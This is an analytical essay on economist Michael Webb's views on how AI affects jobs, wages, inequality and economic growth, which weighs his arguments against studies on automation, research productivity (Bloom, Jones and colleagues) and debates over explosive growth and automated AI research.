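In his first argument, Webb imagines that machines take over farming, food processing and delivery, and a household's grocery bill falls from £400 a month to £50. Workers in those industries lose their jobs, but every household now has £350 a month to spend on other things. Some people will eat at restaurants or see a therapist. Others will bid up rents, which gives their landlords the money to spend, and some will choose to work less.

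He calls it "like an iron law of economics" that the money has to go somewhere, which is true, but it doesn't have to go to workers. If £200 of the old grocery bill paid wages and only £100 of the new spending does, total wages fall even though total spending doesn't. The example also assumes enough competition to bring the price of food down to £50. Otherwise, the food companies will keep the difference. Webb relies on the history of farming, which provided 90% of American jobs in 1790 and provides 1.7% today. Over that time, people spent the money they saved on things that took a lot of human work to produce.

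Second, he argues that automation can increase employment in the industry being automated. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened so many more branches that the total number of tellers rose. Webb credits this example to the economist James Bessen. Banks were also opening more branches because American lawmakers were removing restrictions on where they could open them.

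The number of tellers later fell, from about 600,000 in 2008 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cash machines had taken over one of a teller's tasks, but customers still had other reasons to visit a branch. Online banking let them do most of their business without going to one. The example therefore supports Webb only where AI does part of a job and customers still want a person to do the rest.

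Employers also choose whether to use higher productivity to produce more or to employ fewer people. Webb thinks a company whose salespeople become five times as productive will usually keep them all and sell more. A care home whose owners mainly want to cut costs might respond to more productive nurses by firing half of them.

The third argument is that occupations shrink mostly because young people stop entering them. Webb, who studied British manufacturing during its long decline, recalls that the number of 25-year-olds in it fell by about 90% between 1990 and 2010, while the number of 55-year-olds rose. Older workers kept the jobs they knew, and younger ones started elsewhere. When young people avoid an occupation, it can even run short of workers. Webb suggests that predictions about AI reading scans may have put some doctors off radiology before the technology could replace radiologists.

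Telephone operators are a good test case because each city switched to automatic dialing on a known date. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that had switched with those that had not. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Yet the employment rate of later groups of young women did not fall. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, and others took lower-paid work in food service.

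Webb is right about the young women in this case, but too optimistic about the existing operators. Ten years later, the operators were less likely to have a job than similar women in cities that had not switched, and those who worked were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. AT&T replaced the local switchboards in a city almost at once, so it could not wait for operators to leave.

Webb makes an exception for older workers in towns with one large employer. Their children are at school nearby, and if the employer closes, their houses lose value and no comparable job exists. He says workers who lose their jobs in large plant closures often suffer a lasting fall in pay of about 25%. He suspects that AI will cause less of this because office work is concentrated in cities, but he had not looked into it carefully. The operators' losses suggest that older workers with long experience in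 a disappearing job can be harmed even outside one-employer towns.

It is also uncertain whether today's young people can move into other work as easily as the telephone operators' successors did. About 2% of employed young women were operators, and office work was expanding. AI, by contrast, affects many office occupations at once, including secretarial work. Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen recently, but this doesn't show whether they have found equally good work elsewhere.

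### If AI could do 90% of cognitive tasks

Webb thinks most people would still have work if AI could do 90% of cognitive tasks. He points out that machines have already taken over 90% of the jobs of 1790, but this took a century or two. Firms could not repeat this in five years, because they lack the money and have to keep producing food and flying planes while they change.

He also stresses that he is talking about cognitive work. Caring for an old person requires someone to be in the room, and most parents will not want robots to raise their children. Meanwhile, workers are becoming a smaller share of the population, as people study longer and live longer in retirement. The average American work week has fallen from about 70 hours in 1870 to about 35. Webb expects people to take part of the gains from AI as more free time, and those who retire early will need others to look after them.

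The strongest reply is that AI may also do the new tasks. Farmworkers moved into factories and offices because tractors could not assemble cars or keep accounts. A general-purpose AI could learn a newly invented job as fast as a person could, and robots could eventually do the physical ones. History would then be a poor guide, since no earlier machine could also do the jobs that displaced workers moved into. Anthropic's cost figures show that robots are still too expensive for most physical work, but this protects workers only until the price falls.

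The remaining work is what customers want a person to do, even if a machine could do it as well. There may be a lot of it, but it could still pay poorly. In his own career advice, Webb says that if AI did a family doctor's diagnosing and prescribing, the doctor's remaining job would mostly be empathy, which many people can provide, and the pay would be lower. His hope that the lowest wages will keep rising depends partly on more education and higher minimum wages.

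Webb advises individuals to learn skills that are rare and that complement what a language model does. He cites the economist David Deming, who found that wages grew fastest in jobs requiring both technical and social skills. Webb also recommends building a network of people who trust you, learning to direct teams of AIs, and collecting information that is not public, such as what a politician privately thinks. People who want stability can enter a profession with a strong professional body. This is good advice for someone competing with other workers, but not everyone can have rare skills.

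### Who gains first

Webb expects AI's effect on inequality to change over time. He bases this on "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for a period in early industrial Britain when workers gained little from growth. Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, after which wages caught up.

Webb argues that automation first makes capital scarce because every firm wants money for new machines, so people with money to invest receive most of the gains. Once the machines are in place, capital becomes less scarce, and entrepreneurs find ways to make workers more productive with them. He thinks AI could follow the same path, perhaps faster. But workers will become more productive only if they still add something to what the machines do, and whether they will is disputed because AI may be able to learn the new tasks.

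AI may also help some workers more than others within the same occupation. Webb's favorite early study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. The least skilled agents improved a lot, while the most skilled hardly improved. Webb thinks this is because an agent can't do better than solving the customer's problem, and the best agents were already doing that. In the study's final version, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the average gain was 15%, and the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly.

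He contrasts this with an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which professionals wrote press releases and delicate emails. Webb says ChatGPT helped people about equally whatever they thought of their own writing. But Noy and Zhang also graded a first task that everyone did without AI. The people who wrote worse on that task gained more from ChatGPT, so the two experiments agree more than he suggests.

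Later evidence supports his refusal to generalize from them. Otis and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, while struggling owners did worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. An assistant that supplies the right answer helps people who didn't know it, but general advice is more useful to people who can judge it. Even when novices gain more from AI, firms may respond by hiring fewer of them.

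The split of income between workers and owners currently looks more like the first half of Engels' pause. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (*International Business Times*, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first with a labor share below half since records began in 1929. AI may have contributed, but labor's share had been drifting down since about 2000, long before firms could invest in language models.

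## Could AI make ideas easier to find and growth explosive?

The case for explosive growth (growth many times faster than today's, such as 30% a year) rests on AI doing research. New ideas drive most long-run growth in rich countries, so an economy that found ideas much faster might also grow much faster. Webb co-wrote one of the best-known papers on how much research is needed to produce growth.

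### How much research it takes to keep growing

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begin with a simple relationship:

**Growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers**

If the number of researchers rises and growth doesn't, then research productivity, the growth produced per unit of research effort, must have fallen. Webb and his coauthors measure the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired.

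Their best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35% a year, stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew more than 18-fold. By 2014, each researcher was therefore contributing about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, so the industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep up the pace.

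Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked. The breadth of the decline matters because falling productivity in one field need not slow the whole economy if researchers can move to a more promising one. For yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, most of their estimates of the decline are between 3% and 10% a year. Research productivity fell by about 3.5% a year for new drugs, and by 4% to 7% for reducing deaths from heart disease, depending on whether they measured research by publications or clinical trials. Among publicly traded firms it fell by around 10% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity is down by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

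These percentages don't show which field gives the best return on extra research, because chips improved much faster than everything else. Research effort on chips doubled in ten years, and chip density doubled five times in the same period. For the whole economy, the paper's estimates imply that doubling research effort yields only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

### Are ideas the problem, or growth?

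Bloom and colleagues measure ideas indirectly, by counting each 1% improvement as the same quantity of ideas, whatever the starting point. Suppose a plant breeder adds one bushel per acre to wheat yields every year. That is a 5% gain when the yield is 20 bushels and a 1% gain when it is 100. On this measure, the breeder's research productivity has fallen by four-fifths, although the annual gain in bushels is the same.

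In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object to this way of measuring ideas. They note that Bloom and colleagues themselves call it "just a convenient definition" and concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some senses be a more accurate title. Alston and Pardey say they would object much less to a paper with that title.

The most thorough challenge, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), counts patents instead. It links them to the records of all American private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents and breakthrough patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending both rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents increased by about 2.6% in the late 1970s and by 4.8% in the 2010s. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also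 had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. But the part of firms' growth that their own patents do not explain declined after the early 1990s.

This is good evidence that companies have not become worse at inventing. It is weaker evidence against the 2020 paper's numbers because, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, more research can bring more patents each year without making the stock of patents grow at a faster rate. They also note that patents cover only some ideas. In their main estimates, patents account for just over a quarter of the sales growth of patenting firms.

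*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) offers one explanation of how both findings could be true. It reports that in American manufacturing, the productivity gain from an extra dollar of a firm's research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that new ideas also seem to make rivals' technology obsolete sooner. Each firm can then profit from its research while the economy as a whole gains much less.

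The dispute is mostly about what to call the result. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy finds considerable agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant proportional progress. But the cause matters for AI. If each researcher contributes less than before, a huge supply of artificial researchers could make up for it. Extra ideas may go unused, however, if the problem is in turning ideas into growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), which employs Goldschlag, draws this implication from the patent study. Webb makes a similar argument against explosive growth, so some of the best evidence for his argument comes from critics of his own paper.

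### When research would speed itself up

Both sides of the debate about AI and growth cite the 2020 paper. Skeptics take it as a sign that the easy discoveries are gone. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that growth from AI could soon slow for this reason, particularly if a lack of progress in one industry holds back others that depend on it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that research gets harder but says this may be only a minor friction if AI becomes a useful researcher first. Charles Jones, one of Webb's co-authors, thinks growth could slow markedly as education and research effort stop rising, but that AI might eventually augment or replace human researchers.

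AI could change the outcome because the number of AI programs doing research can grow as the technology improves. If research makes these programs twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them to do the next round of research. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. If efficiency less than doubles, each round of progress leads to a smaller one, and growth slows.

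Ho and Whitfill estimated this return for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If AI did all AI research, the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and a return only slightly below one would reverse the conclusion. The return for the whole economy is only about a third, so better technology alone would not sustain acceleration there. The economy would also have to keep building more computers to do the research.

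Efficiency also doesn't help with work that AI cannot do. Suppose it takes ten years to develop a drug, and one of those years is a trial in patients that nobody can shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would be only ten times as fast. If the trial took five of the ten years, it would be only twice as fast. Economists call such steps weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which weak links hold growth back even though AI can automate both production and research. It also describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough. Weak links matter in both models, but the models differ in whether AI takes over those tasks before they slow everything down.

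### Webb against Davidson

Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could transform the economy, had made the case for explosive growth on the same podcast earlier in 2023. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) pairs excerpts from the two interviews. Davidson argues that because the brain is a physical system, people will eventually build machines that can do what it does. They can then make the machines more efficient, run them day and night, and build more of them.

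He also appeals to history. Hunter-gatherers lived in much the same way for tens of thousands of years. After the invention of farming, major changes came every few hundred or thousand years, and since the Industrial Revolution they have come about every fifty. Another acceleration would fit the pattern, which is a reason not to dismiss explosive growth as absurd. But two accelerations are very few to extrapolate from, and growth in rich countries has slowed since the 1950s despite the spread of computers.

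Webb agrees with Davidson about research. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that language models would have a huge effect on the speed of research and that GPT-4 had already made ideas much easier to find. He objects that in growth models a discovery raises output immediately, whereas doctors, managers and officials first have to agree to use it. He expects them to delay AI's inventions as they delayed earlier ones.

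Rodriguez said she thought Davidson would reply that people who resist a technology accept it within five or ten years, or retire. Webb answered that by then there would be twenty years of newer inventions, each with its own set of people blocking it.

His answer works only if there is a limit to how much change people can absorb in a year. A delay of fixed length would postpone explosive growth without preventing it. If every idea took twenty years to reach the economy, and ideas were improving productivity by 30% a year in 2030, output would grow by 30% a year in 2050. A hospital that had waited twenty years could also skip the older inventions and adopt the newest. A limit on yearly change is plausible where regulators review one drug at a time or a firm has to retrain its staff. But AI could help with both, so the limit might rise as AI improves.

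Webb's second reason for doubt comes from the economist Robert Gordon. Some improvements, such as the change from an outdoor toilet to a flushing one, can happen only once, and almost nothing since has improved daily life as much. Webb still expects AI to make the world "quite unrecognisable" within decades, with a huge effect on GDP, but he thinks indefinite growth of 30% a year is unlikely.

The word "indefinitely" makes this a modest claim. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years and is almost 14 times as large after a decade. Someone could expect a decade of such growth and still agree with Webb that it would not last. Webb also declined to rule anything out. He said that he could go on proposing bottlenecks forever and Davidson could go on dismissing them.

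The economists on the IGM panel, prominent professors whom the University of Chicago regularly polls, expect less from AI than Webb does. As he remembered it, nearly all of them had recently said that AI would not have a big effect on GDP in the near future, and that it might at best match the internet. He finds their reasoning respectable. In the early 1960s, people were right that computers could do a large share of the country's work, but it took fifty years for that to happen. Still, he thinks these economists may not have thought much about how AI differs from earlier technologies. Webb is closer to Davidson on how much AI will eventually change, though he agrees more with the panel about how long people will take to allow those changes.

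### The evidence so far

AI is doing a growing share of AI research, which suits automation because AI agents can quickly test whether a change helps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

These gains support what Webb said about research but hardly test what he said about adoption. An AI company wants to use its own inventions and can try them the same day, without needing approval from a medical association or a bank's customers. AI progress could therefore accelerate inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy lags years behind.

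Coming up with good ideas may be another bottleneck, though Webb did not emphasize it in 2023. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers often expected generating research ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, and limits on computing power came up in eleven interviews. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares 912 economics papers written by AI with human ones, and attributes about 71% of the gap in quality to the ideas and 29% to the execution. Only seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both. Models have been improving quickly, so these results may soon be out of date.

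Webb saw no sign of faster economic growth in 2023, telling Rodriguez and colleagues that the GDP and productivity figures showed nothing unusual. He also mentioned a paper in which the Yale economist Bill Nordhaus tested whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point at which growth becomes explosive, and found that it was not near. Webb's account predicts this, since discoveries should come well before their effect on output, but so do the view that AI is an ordinary technology and Davidson's account, in which explosive growth comes only once AI can do most of what people do. Webb compared economic statistics to a rear-view mirror and said that anything really big would appear in many other places first. A better test of his argument would be whether the drugs and materials that AI helps to discover reach customers any faster than earlier ones did.
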